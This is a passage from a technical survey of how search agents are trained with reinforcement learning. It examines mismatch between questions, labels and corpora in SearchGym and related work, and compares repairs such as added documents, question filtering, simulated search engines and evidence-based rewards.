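Zhang and colleagues try to avoid mismatch by generating the questions, labels and documents from one set of invented facts. SearchGym, the training environment they published in January 2026, is a small fictional world with its own encyclopedia. In principle, an agent can find the answer to every question about it.

### From a schema to a question

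The process starts with a schema, which lists the kinds of entity the world can contain and how they can be connected. The kinds include people, cities, countries, companies and universities. Each attribute is either a plain value, such as a birth year, or a link to another entity. The schema also limits how many links of each type an entity can have. For example, a person has exactly one spouse and a city lies in one country, but a country can contain many cities.

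A program fills in the schema with fictional entities to produce a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' prompts, one link connects a person called Elara Vance to Astral University, where Vance graduated. Another connects the university to Silverwind City.

DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, then writes one page for each entity from a sheet of facts taken from the graph. Its instructions allow plausible background detail but no new names, dates, numbers or relationships. For instance, it must not add that a person's spouse comes from the same country. Each page has its own web address and a short summary that covers only some of the facts.

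The pipeline then tests each link for retrievability. For the link from Vance to Astral University, it generates 15 search queries and keeps the link only if at least 5 of them retrieve the university's page. The link from the university to Silverwind City must pass the same test, with the city's page as the target.

A program samples chains of surviving links, never using the same entity twice in a chain. DeepSeek-V3.2 turns each chain into a question that names only the first entity: "In which city is the university that Elara Vance graduated from located?" The label is Silverwind City. An agent can find it by looking up Vance, then looking up the university named there.

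Zhang and colleagues call a question Simple if it is based on one chain. A Parallel question requires comparing or combining the results of two chains, for example to determine which of two people is older. In a Combo question, the answer to one chain is needed to start the next.

| Links | Simple | Parallel | Combo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 20,384 | 2,913 | – |
| 4–6 | 11,264 | 2,019 | – |
| More than 6 | – | 1,870 | 2,622 |

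The world has about 3,600 documents and 41,000 questions. Generating them cost $50 ($15 for the documents and $35 for the questions), or about a tenth of a cent per question, although training still requires expensive graphics processors.

### What the retrievability test guarantees

Let q be the probability that a plausible query retrieves the target page. If the 15 queries were independent, a link would pass with probability

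$$\sum_{k=5}^{15}\binom{15}{k}q^k(1-q)^{15-k}.$$

The formula gives 94% when q is 0.5 and 16% when q is 0.2. The test therefore removes most hard-to-find links, but some get through. Queries about the same link also tend to be similar, which makes the outcome less predictable than the formula implies.

A chain of surviving links can still be hard to follow. If a third of queries work for each link, an agent that searches once per link completes a six-link chain once in 729 attempts on average. Agents can retry failed searches, and many links probably pass by a wide margin. But training allows only 16 turns, so an agent that runs a search and opens a page for every link can cover only eight links, and the longest chains have 12.

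The test also shows only that the next page in the chain can be found, not that any page states the fact linking it to the previous one. To learn where Vance studied, for example, an agent would normally read Vance's page, but the test for that link looks for the university's page. Whether the linking fact appears depends on whether DeepSeek-V3.2 copied it correctly, and Zhang and colleagues report no error rate for the model's pages.

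### Labels that can still be wrong

A retrievable answer may not be the only correct one. One example question in the prompts, "In which city are there 7 universities?", is labeled Zarnok. If another city also has seven universities, an agent that finds it scores 0 for a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues describe no check for this, although they reject a similar question in another prompt partly because it could match several cities. Combo questions carry the same risk. One asks for the headquarters of the company founded in a particular year, but several companies may have been founded that year.

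In another example, the question doesn't match the label. The chain runs from the number 126 to Seeker University, which has that many research awards, then to the city of Zorvan, and finally to Zorvan's sister city, Xandor, which is the label. But the prompt's example of a good question is "In which city is the university that has 126 research awards located?" The correct answer is Zorvan, so an agent that found it would score 0.

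Another prompt states the same chain correctly, and one faulty example isn't enough to estimate how many of the 41,000 questions are mislabeled. But the example shows how mismatch can return when someone rewrites a verified chain in ordinary language.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method, generating pages and questions about fictional people from fixed rules, without a language model. Each question also exists as a small logic program, which searches the whole graph and returns every correct answer. The agent can give several answers, and its reward is an F1 score that counts whole answers instead of words. This method makes the labels much more reliable, but the language is repetitive and the questions are stilted, such as one asking for the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice.

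### Search, page access and the two-stage curriculum

SearchGym's agents can take two actions. Search returns five results with short extracts and web addresses, and Access opens a page in full. An agent therefore has to judge from an extract whether a page is worth reading. Search-R1's agents don't make this choice, because the text of the top three passages goes straight into their context.

Training uses GRPO with token F1 as the reward and has two stages. The first stage uses only Simple questions with up to six links. The second adds Parallel and Combo questions and a larger share of long chains. Starting with short chains makes sense because an untrained agent would fail most long ones and learn little from them.

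Training ends with 200 steps on real questions and the local Wikipedia, a phase that Zhang and colleagues call minimal alignment. At 128 questions per step, this phase uses 25,600 questions and about 205,000 rollouts. That is small compared with the synthetic training, but it is as many rollouts as 80 steps in the Search-R1 setup.

### Results on real questions

The next table compares agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The first column of results is the average accuracy, in percent, on seven question sets with Wiki-18 as the corpus. A language model judged the answers, so these scores are not comparable with exact-match scores. GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch contain harder research questions, which the agents answered using the live web. On these two, an agent gets credit for a question if any of four attempts is correct.

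| Agent | Seven question sets | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGym | 58.56 | 42.72 | 49.00 |
| ASearcher, trained on a local corpus | 56.61 | 26.21 | 43.00 |
| ASearcher, trained on the live web | 54.64 | 38.83 | 32.00 |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 52.63 | – | – |
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 39.70 | – | – |

SearchGym's agent beat the locally trained ASearcher on all seven sets, but the average lead is about 2 points. If single training runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in the Qwen2.5-3B experiments on Wiki-18, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the lead is less than twice that. Zhang and colleagues used the released versions of the other agents rather than retraining them, so the agents also differ in questions, prompts and training settings.

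On GAIA, the SearchGym agent answered 44 of 103 questions correctly, compared with 40 for the web-trained ASearcher. Its lead on xbench-DeepSearch was much larger, at 17 points, and accounts for about a third of the main result, a 10.6% relative gain over ASearcher across all nine benchmarks. The SearchGym agent also searched less on the two research benchmarks, averaging 3.71 searches per question compared with 5.92, but it opened more pages and wrote more text.

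The choice of starting model made a surprisingly large difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.51 on the seven sets, 12 points below the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. It also fell below the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which averaged 49.51 after the same kind of training. Accurate rewards can't explain these differences, because all three models trained on the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still beat the corresponding Search-R1 agents, which averaged 39.67 with PPO and 42.87 with GRPO.

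SearchGym training helped most on multi-hop questions. Qwen3-8B scored 78.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA after the training, compared with 31.3 for the untrained model with one-shot RAG. On Natural Questions and PopQA, which mostly need a single lookup, RAG was slightly better than the trained agent. Zhao and colleagues' agents showed a similar pattern. Restoring the missing documents to their training corpus produced large gains on multi-hop questions and almost none on PopQA.

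### How much of the lead comes from clean rewards?

Zhang and colleagues attribute SearchGym's advantage over Search-R1 to clean, verifiable training data, and its steady training curve to the absence of wrong rewards. They did not train an agent on an unverified version of the same world, which they would need to do to test this explanation. Their ablations, which removed one component at a time, all kept the verified questions.

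The first column below combines their separate averages for single-hop and multi-hop sets.

| Version | Seven question sets | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58.6 | 42.72 | 49.00 |
| Search returns full pages, no Access action | 53.3 | 35.92 | 45.00 |
| All question types mixed from the start | 52.9 | 33.98 | 48.00 |
| First stage only | 53.5 | 28.16 | 37.00 |

Removing any one of these components lowered the average score on the seven sets by at least 5 points. Each reduced version scored below both ASearcher agents and less than a point above Search-R1 with PPO. For example, an agent with verified questions but no curriculum averaged 52.9, compared with Search-R1's 52.6. The lead therefore depended on the curriculum and the page-access action as well as the verified questions.

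These results don't measure the value of verification itself. Verification may still be useful, since the components may depend on one another. A curriculum depends on telling easy questions from hard ones, and even a simple question looks hard if its label is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a version without the 200 steps on Wikipedia, so the effect of those steps is also unknown. The steps used the same kind of benchmark data that the researchers blame for wrong rewards, and may have included questions from the training portions of the test sets. Some of the apparent transfer from a fictional world to the real one could therefore come from practice on real questions.

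The most direct experiment would be to rerun the pipeline without the 5-of-15 rule, drawing the same number of questions from the unfiltered links and keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many links the rule removed. If it removed very few, agents trained with and without the rule would probably perform about equally well, and the clean rewards would come from generating questions and documents together rather than from the rule.

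### Fictional facts as a guard against memory

The effect of verifying that questions can be answered is also hard to separate from the effect of inventing the facts. An agent can't have learned invented facts in earlier training, so an answer from parametric memory will rarely earn a reward. In one SearchGym test question, the agent must find the official language of the country where a fictional person was born. The agent trained in SearchGym found the birth city, then the country, then the language, Fhalth. An ASearcher agent stopped early and answered "English". If the person were real, that guess would often match the label, and training would reinforce it.

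An agent can still guess some answers correctly. It has an even chance when asked which of two people is older. Some other questions have small numbers as answers, such as "one" for the number of universities in a city. Kabra and colleagues left all "how many" questions out of their fictional world because agents can easily exploit them.

An agent could also memorise the invented facts during training. SearchGym's agents made five passes through training questions about 3,600 entities, and its test set uses new questions about the same world. Kabra and colleagues tested for memorisation by moving their trained agents to a new fictional world of the same size. The agents did as well there as in the old one, so they had learned more than its facts. However, they had seen each training question only once.

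#### FictionalHot and the problem of low scores

Fictional content can also stop an agent from answering test questions from memory. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called FictionalHot from a 10% sample of questions in seven existing sets. GPT-5 replaced the real names with invented ones (Taylor Swift became Lila Starling) and wrote new documents with new answers. The researchers added these documents to Wiki-18, so an agent has to find them among millions of real passages.

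Without searching, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.408 on TriviaQA, a set of real trivia questions, and 0.001 on FictionalHot, where the invented names kept it from answering from memory. With search, Search-R1 scored 0.034 on FictionalHot, and ReSeek, whose agents judge how useful each search result is, scored 0.061.

The low scores with search are weak evidence about search skill. When Li and colleagues replaced the local corpus with Google, ReSeek still scored 0.059, although Google had none of the invented documents. They regard the unchanged score as expected, but if the agent had been finding its answers in those documents, its score should have dropped towards 0.001. Either most of its matches came from something else, such as guesses, or the evaluation was faulty. Two versions trained with PPO scored 0.388 and 0.291, far above the rest, and the paper doesn't explain why.

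A low score on fictional questions is ambiguous even when the evaluation works. The agent may be bad at searching, or it may miss the background knowledge that usually guides its searches. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, address this with two versions of the same corpus. One uses real names and the other invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale. The facts and questions otherwise have the same structure. The knowledge advantage is

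$$\text{KA} = P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{fictional}},$$

where P is the model's score on each version. Letting models retrieve documents reduced this gap but didn't close it.

#### Fictional and real training data compared

Kabra and colleagues provide a closer comparison of training data than SearchGym does. They trained the same models either on 55,000 questions about a fictional world of 1,000 people or on 55,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with the 2018 Wikipedia. Both runs used GRPO, the same retriever and one pass through the data. The table gives token F1 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with one seed.

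| Test set | Before training | Fictional training data | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 61.5 | 65.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 30.3 | 56.0 | 62.5 |
| MuSiQue | 21.9 | 41.0 | 41.4 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 35.9 | 37.6 |
| SynthWorlds, fictional names | 9.9 | 34.8 | 25.1 |
| FRAMES | 12.6 | 27.6 | 21.3 |

Training on real data gave better results on the three older sets, despite the mismatch between the training questions and the 2018 Wikipedia. Fictional data worked better on FRAMES, a newer set of harder multi-hop questions, and on the fictional version of SynthWorlds. Over two seeds, the knowledge advantage was 8 points before training, rose to 11 with real data and fell to 0 with fictional data. This is good evidence that training on invented facts makes an agent less dependent on familiar names.

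The results give less support to clean rewards as a general explanation. If wrong rewards were the main weakness of real training data, training on the fictional data should have led to better results more consistently. It gave a higher average on the newer sets for both Qwen models, but not for Llama-3.2-3B or Phi-4-mini. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reward accuracy, because the fictional data also has simpler language, longer chains and no familiar facts. Training one agent on each version of SynthWorlds would measure the effect of fiction more cleanly, since the labels would be equally accurate in both.

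Some of the benefit may have little to do with searching. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained models on fictional multi-hop questions with all the relevant documents in the prompt, and the models improved on real ones. They had learned to combine facts without writing a query, and a search agent trained in a fictional world could gain from the same practice.

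### What a small, consistent world doesn't teach

In SearchGym, a statement is true if it agrees with the graph. As long as the pages and questions reproduce the graph correctly, an answer that the corpus supports is also true and matches the label. In the real world, an answer can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and a retrievability test can't ensure that it meets all three. For example, if Wiki-18 ranks India's economy seventh, queries could retrieve that ranking 15 times out of 15 even though it is out of date.

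SearchGym's agents also get no practice with sources that disagree. Each entity has one page, and the instructions for writing it forbid contradictions. An agent can therefore trust the first relevant page it opens, which is a risky habit on the web. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, eight copies of a false claim overturned most of the correct answers agents had previously given. Nobody appears to have run that test on an agent trained in SearchGym.

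Documents can also contradict what a model remembers. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in documents with fictitious ones and tested how well models reasoned about the altered text. Accuracy fell as the share rose towards half, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The paper attributes the dip to conflicts between the text and what the models knew about the remaining familiar names. A wholly fictional world contains few such conflicts, so it gives an agent little practice in resolving them.

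SearchGym also doesn't teach an agent to report that it found nothing. Every question is supposed to have an answer, so admitting failure scores 0, just as it does in Search-R1. But users will ask questions that the available documents can't answer.

The small size of the corpus may be less of a problem. Kabra and colleagues tested their agents on a pooled corpus that mixed the documents of six benchmarks, including near-duplicates with different names. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent's average score fell by only 1.9 points, about as much as the untrained model's. But the trained Llama agent lost 5.2 points, and even the pooled corpus was much tidier than the web.

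Agents can also learn bad search habits from accurate rewards. Kabra and colleagues trained some agents on questions with rare details, such as an exact date of birth. Pasting the whole question into the search engine often retrieved the right page, so the agents stopped breaking questions into parts. One of them later had to find the song that Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". It searched for six versions of the full question and gave the wrong song. An agent trained on questions without those details first looked up the performer, Julian Lennon, and then found the answer, "Hey Jude".

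SearchGym may encourage the same shortcut, because some of its chains start from a rare number, such as a company's exact revenue. Correct labels wouldn't prevent this, since the shortcut produces correct answers in training. Correct labels also don't guarantee stable training. When Kabra and colleagues trained Llama on the questions with rare details, one run broke down even though a logic program had computed every label.

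## Completing real collections, filtering questions and changing the reward

Researchers who want to keep real documents can add the missing ones, drop or correct faulty questions, or change what the reward measures. No single repair fixes every kind of mismatch. Adding documents doesn't correct a wrong label, for example, and filtering questions more strictly doesn't add missing evidence to the corpus.

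### Searching the web with the answer in hand

Zhao and colleagues could build Wiki-fixed because their three question sets list the documents behind each answer. Many question sets have no such list. *OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the labels to find supporting documents for about 6,000 hard research questions. It sent each question, joined with its label, to a commercial search engine, then cleaned and deduplicated the returned pages.

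This produced about 10,000 "gold" documents, which together are supposed to contain enough evidence to derive each label. Li and colleagues mixed them with 15 million ordinary web pages, so an agent still has to find them. All later searches ran offline. At $1 per thousand searches, one search per question costs about $6. Sending the agents' 5.76 million searches to the same search engine would have cost $5,760.

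OpenResearcher produces examples for supervised training, with no reinforcement learning. The large model GPT-OSS-120B attempted each question 16 times without seeing the label. Li and colleagues kept about 55,000 attempts whose answers matched the label and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 difficult questions with its own fixed corpus.

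They also repeated the process without the gold documents.

| | With gold documents | Without gold documents |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's gold-document hit rate | 29.54% | 1.73% |
| Large model's accuracy | 56.86% | 43.81% |
| Trained model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus | 54.81% | 6.35% |

Without the gold documents, the trained model did worse than before training. One possible reason is that the large model still answered correctly in 44% of its attempts, often from memory. A smaller model that imitates those attempts learns to state an answer even when its searches find nothing, but it remembers fewer facts.

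The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The 54.81% figure is identical to the main result, which used 16 attempts per question, but this test used four. The run without gold documents may therefore have had less training data as well as worse data.

If the hit rate is the share of attempts that reached a gold document, nearly half of the correct answers in the first column came from attempts that didn't reach one. Some of the facts in the gold documents were probably also on the 15 million other pages, and the large model had probably learned others during training.

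In another test, Li and colleagues trained a model only on attempts that ended in wrong answers. Accuracy was 55.06%, about the same as after training on correct attempts. Imitation seems to teach search habits that don't depend much on the final answer, so a wrong label does little harm when it only selects examples. But in reinforcement learning, the same label determines whether an update encourages or discourages the whole rollout.

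A wrong label can still distort the corpus, because the query used to find the gold documents includes the label. For the question about India's second-longest-serving chief minister, a query that includes "Indira Gandhi" will tend to return pages about Gandhi. Li and colleagues do not describe checking whether the pages support the label or whether the label is true.

### Reinforcement learning on 32 million local pages

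In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded the corpus and the question set together and used both for reinforcement learning. They began with about 10 million pages, including Wikipedia and BBC News articles. A language model wrote questions and short answers from these pages, and another prompt filtered out poor ones. For each remaining question, they searched the live web using only the question and added the results to the corpus. About 220,000 searches, costing $220, brought the corpus to 32 million pages from more than a million websites.

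The agent, based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, first imitated 68,231 successful rollouts by a larger agent. It then trained with GRPO in two stages, with harder questions and longer rollouts in the second. A language model compared each answer with the label and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows accuracy in tests on the live web.

| Stage | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
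| Before training | 28.2% | 21.0% |
| After imitation | 55.6% | 64.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 78.0% |

Training took 73.2 million search and page requests, which would have cost between $59,000 and $243,000 online. Qu and colleagues report that training stayed stable for more than 700 steps.

These results show that reinforcement learning on a large local collection can produce an agent that works well on the live web. How much the added pages contributed is unclear, because the ablations varied the questions, the update rule and the curriculum, but not the corpus. A run with the same questions and only the original 10 million pages would measure the value of the other 22 million.

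After the model writes a question, Qu and colleagues delete the source page so that the agent has to find the fact elsewhere. This step could itself create mismatch, because it removes the one page known to support the label. If no other page in the collection states the fact, the question becomes unanswerable.

### What a documented snapshot specifies

A researcher can only check whether a corpus contains the evidence if its contents are known. Many papers say that an agent searches Wikipedia without saying which version or how they prepared it. Xiong and Zhang list these choices for their own search environment:

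- **Source:** the English Wikipedia dump of 1 June 2026, with 7,189,602 articles.
- **Text:** cleaned articles that keep section headings and tables, split into 10,837,506 passages of about 1,536 tokens.
- **Search:** a keyword index and a vector index, whose rankings the program combines by default.
- **Actions:** search, open a page and submit an answer, with at most 20 rounds per question.
- **Scoring:** token F1 and a language model judge, with the judge's full prompt.

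Several of these choices affect whether an agent can find the evidence. Keeping tables preserves facts that Wiki-18 lost, and longer passages are less likely to separate a fact from the name it refers to. The round limit also matters, because Qwen3.5-9B submitted an answer on only 73% of MuSiQue questions and many of the other attempts ran out of rounds. Without this figure, a reader might blame the corpus for those failures.

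Documentation makes missing evidence easier to detect but doesn't supply it. Xiong and Zhang describe no check that their snapshot contains the evidence for each question. They built the environment to test agents and report no reinforcement learning in it. Anyone who trained agents in it would have to deal with labels several years older than the documents.

### Finding faulty questions

An unanswerable question is easiest to detect when the dataset names the documents that support each answer, because a program can check whether the local corpus contains them. Otherwise, a researcher can search the corpus with the question and label together, then ask a model whether the results support the label. This test can miss evidence spread over several documents, and it can accept a passage that mentions the label for an unrelated reason.

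Undated and unclear questions can often be recognised from their wording. Qu and colleagues filter questions by having a language model check seven conditions. The question must make sense on its own, be clearly stated and have only one interpretation. It must not be open-ended or common knowledge. The answer must be specific enough to verify, and a question about something that changes must include a date.

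For example, the filter is instructed to reject "What is Frances Tiafoe's current career tour-level finals record?" but accept a version that asks for the tennis player's record after the final of a named 2025 tournament. Both questions have the label "3 wins, 7 losses", but only the second question's answer will stay the same.

Even a question with a date can have more than one answer. One of Qu and colleagues' sample questions asks for the total global population in 2025, for which organisations publish different estimates. The filter also uses only the question and the label, so it can't check whether the label is true or whether the corpus supports it. The label "Kwaheri" for the monkey in *The Lion King* could pass because it is specific, even though the monkey's name is Rafiki.

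Detecting a wrong label requires evidence from outside the question–label pair. For questions about images, *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) removes those without supporting evidence, corrects labels that conflict with the documents, and adds constraints to questions that are too vague. In one case, the label was the range "112 - 158" because the dataset's builders had taken 135 ± 23 from Wikidata, but the Wikipedia article in the corpus gave only 131 days.

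Correcting such a label keeps the question in use. The new label is correct by the corpus standard but may still be false if the article is wrong or out of date. The same procedure could work for search agents, but someone would have to read the evidence for each disputed label.

#### Filtering by success rate

Qu and colleagues also filter questions by difficulty. Before each training stage, the agent attempts every question eight times, and they keep only the questions it answers correctly between one and seven times. This saves computing time because the discarded questions would rarely produce an update.

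Discarding questions that the agent always or never gets right is a poor way to filter out mismatch. Of the 3,321 questions whose evidence was missing from Wiki-18, this rule would discard the 2,455 that Search-R1 always or never got right. It would keep the 866 with mixed results, the ones that affect training. Zhao and colleagues found between 698 and 890 such questions with the other three training methods. Similarly, the rule drops a question with a wrong label if the agent never guesses that label, but keeps it if the agent sometimes does.

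#### The cost of discarding questions

Filtering often leaves enough questions for training. If the SearchGym audit's rate of 20.64% applies to all 169,615 questions in Search-R1's training data, discarding every flagged question would remove about 35,000 and leave about 135,000. Many of the discarded questions would probably have been harmless if the corpus dated from the same time as their labels.

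The kinds of question lost may matter more. Zhao and colleagues' Search-R1 agent gained more from restoring the missing evidence than from discarding the questions that needed it. Qu and colleagues' filter rejects all yes/no questions, which removes many lucky guesses but also practice at a common kind of comparison.

### Live search and simulated search engines

Live web search gives an agent access to most of the documents that a fixed corpus lacks, including recent ones. Like a current copy of Wikipedia, it also makes outdated labels more harmful, because an agent that finds the current answer scores 0. The same query may return different pages on different days, and a site may fail to load, so two equally good rollouts can earn different rewards.

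Qu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that this matters. They compare their agent with AgentCPM-Explore, an agent of the same size trained on the live web, which scored 63.9% on GAIA. They report that its developers named the unstable web as a major source of reward noise, and that reinforcement learning added only 3.8 points to its GAIA score. The two agents also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live search.

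In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the search engine with a language model that writes the search results. They first fine-tuned this simulator on real queries and documents so that its output would resemble real results. During the agent's training, the simulator responds to each query with five short documents. One word in its prompt specifies whether they should be useful or noisy.

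The share of noisy results grows during training, slowly at first. With the default setting, the fraction of the total increase completed by step i of m is

$$\frac{4^{i/m}-1}{3}.$$

Halfway through training, this fraction is only a third. The agent can therefore learn the basic task before the results become unreliable.

Sun and colleagues tested their agents with Google Search. Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator performed about as well as those trained with a real search engine, and a 14-billion-parameter simulator gave better results. The simulator avoids search fees but needs graphics processors. It also rarely lacks evidence, because its prompt contains the training question and its labelled answer.

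That last feature hides mismatch instead of removing it. Given the question about *The Lion King* and the label "Kwaheri", the simulator can write a document that calls the monkey Kwaheri. An agent that would never have guessed this answer can then read it, repeat it and earn a reward.

The simulator can also lead to rewards for poor queries, because it has access to the original question and may supply the answer even when the agent's query is too vague to find it in a real collection. In noisy mode, the simulator withholds useful evidence but the label stays the same, so the agent is rewarded for a lucky guess but not for honestly reporting that it failed to find the answer.

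### Rewarding steps that depend on evidence

*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* keeps the outcome reward and adds a second one for using retrieved passages. Its method, CIPO, measures how much the passages from one search change the probability of what the agent writes next.

Let E be the passages returned at turn t, h everything before them, and a the agent's next reasoning and query, which together have m tokens. The evidence score is

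$$s_t = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid h,E)-\log\pi(a\mid h,\text{masked }E)\Big].$$

The program computes both probabilities for the same text, but for the second it prevents the model from attending to the passages. A score near zero means the agent would probably have written the same thing without the passages. A score of 0.5 means the passages made each token about 1.65 times as probable on average.

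CIPO standardises the evidence scores within each group of rollouts, and does the same separately for the outcome rewards. The advantage of turn t is the sum of the standardised scores from that turn to the end:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T}\tilde{r}_j.$$

The last term, at turn T, is the outcome reward, so every search gets credit for the final answer as well as for its own influence and that of later searches.

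With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CIPO averaged a token F1 of 0.504 on seven question sets. IGPO, which rewards turns that make the label more probable, scored 0.457, and plain GRPO scored 0.429. CIPO increased the time per training step by about 5%.

The ablation makes the gain look larger than it probably is. Its "outcome only" version scored 0.372, and its results are all identical to those listed for Search-R1. Compared with the GRPO run, which is a stronger baseline, the evidence score alone gives no improvement, at 0.430, while combining it with the outcome reward gains 7.5 points. Without the outcome reward, agents also relied on irrelevant passages in 28.9% of rollouts, compared with 9.1% for the combination.

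CIPO reduces answering from memory but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, classified 70.2% of CIPO's correct rollouts as relying mainly on retrieved evidence, compared with 59.4% of IGPO's. CIPO's evidence score also measures influence rather than good judgement, so a repeated false claim would score highly if it changed the agent's next step.

Results from Zhao and colleagues give reason for caution about rewarding individual steps in general. They compared an outcome reward with three methods that reward individual steps, though not CIPO, in five combinations of model and prompt format. The outcome reward had the highest average in three of the five. IGPO came within half a point of the outcome reward with Qwen3-8B, but with the Qwen2.5-7B base model IGPO scored 29.7 and the outcome reward 45.5.

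### Training search before answering

Wang and colleagues divide training into two stages, in a method they call DeSA. The first stage rewards only the search. Let D be all the text retrieved during a rollout:

$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the label occurs in } D\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second stage starts from the resulting model and uses exact match on the final answer.

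Some evidence suggests that search needs its own training. Zhao and colleagues had an untrained model write the next query at each point in a trained agent's rollouts, then compared the results. The Search-R1 agent's queries retrieved 37.2% of the supporting documents, while the untrained model's retrieved 41.7%. Training with an outcome reward had improved the agent's answers but not its individual queries.

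With DeSA, the share of the 3-billion-parameter agent's rollouts with a missing, repeated or invalid search fell from 23.4% to 7.0%, and the share that retrieved the label rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. The agent's average exact match was 0.363 with DeSA and 0.336 with Search-R1. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, the averages were 0.418 with DeSA and 0.396 with Search-R1.

These gains of 2 to 3 points are not much larger than the differences that can arise between training seeds. The case for separate stages is even weaker, because a single stage that weighted both rewards equally scored 0.350 with the smaller model, about halfway between Search-R1 and DeSA.

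The timing of the switch also matters. During the first stage, exact match rose until about step 50 and then dropped abruptly, while the search reward kept improving. The agent was retrieving the label more often but losing its ability to answer. When Wang and colleagues started the second stage after this drop, that stage took longer and was less stable.

The first stage offers some protection against missing evidence. If the label never appears in the retrieved text, every rollout scores 0 and GRPO makes no update, so a lucky guess isn't rewarded. This doesn't work for yes/no questions, because "no" occurs in so many passages. The protection also ends in the second stage, when a match with the label earns a full reward whatever the agent retrieved.

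### One wrong label under different reward rules

None of these rules can repair a wrong label, as the question about chief ministers shows. Its label is "Indira Gandhi". Suppose eight rollouts each search once and then answer. Seven read about chief ministers, never retrieve Gandhi's name, and answer "Jyoti Basu", which their passages support. The eighth guesses "Indira Gandhi", searches for her years in office to confirm the guess, and gives that answer.

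Suppose also that the passages influenced the seven grounded rollouts equally and the eighth one less. The table gives the advantages for each step.

| Reward rule | Grounded searches | Search confirming the guess | "Jyoti Basu" | "Indira Gandhi" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, token F1 or a judge that uses the label | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| DeSA, first stage | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
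| CIPO | 0 | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

Token F1 doesn't help because the two names share no words. A language model judge can recognise a paraphrase, but if it is told to compare the answer with the label, it should reject "Jyoti Basu". DeSA's search reward favours the one search that retrieved the wrong name.

CIPO does better on the search step. Its standardised evidence scores, +0.38 for the grounded rollouts and −2.65 for the guess, exactly cancel the outcome rewards, so training no longer discourages the good searches. At the final answer, only the outcome reward applies, so CIPO still reinforces "Indira Gandhi".

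Changing the label to "Jyoti Basu" would reverse the signs in both answer columns under every rule. The reward rule determines how training uses the label, but it provides no independent evidence of whether the label is true. That evidence has to come from a person, a reliable document or another source outside the reward.

### Which repairs address which mismatch

| Repair | Missing evidence | Undated question or outdated label | Unclear question | Wrong label |
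|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add supporting documents (Wiki-fixed, OpenResearcher) | removes most | leaves | leaves | leaves; a label used as a query can bias the corpus |
| Expand questions and corpus together (LiteResearcher) | reduces; deleting source pages can create more | filter removes most | filter removes many | leaves |
| Document the snapshot (SimpleWikiSearch) | makes it easier to detect | makes conflicting dates easier to detect | leaves | leaves |
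| Discard questions without evidence | removes, but loses training data | leaves | leaves | removes only labels without apparent support |
| Filter by wording | leaves | removes most | removes obvious cases | leaves |
| Filter by success rate | keeps questions with occasional lucky guesses | leaves | leaves | keeps labels that the agent sometimes guesses |
| Correct questions and labels against the corpus | leaves, unless combined with discarding | removes conflicts with the corpus | can add constraints | removes if the corpus is right |
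| Search the live web | removes most | often makes worse | leaves | leaves |
| Simulate the search engine (ZeroSearch) | hides | hides | hides | hides, and makes false answers easier to learn |
| Reward use of evidence (CIPO) | reduces credit for guesses | leaves | leaves | protects some good searches, but not the answer |
| Train search first (DeSA) | withholds credit for most guesses in the first stage only | leaves | leaves | leaves; can reward searches for the wrong answer |
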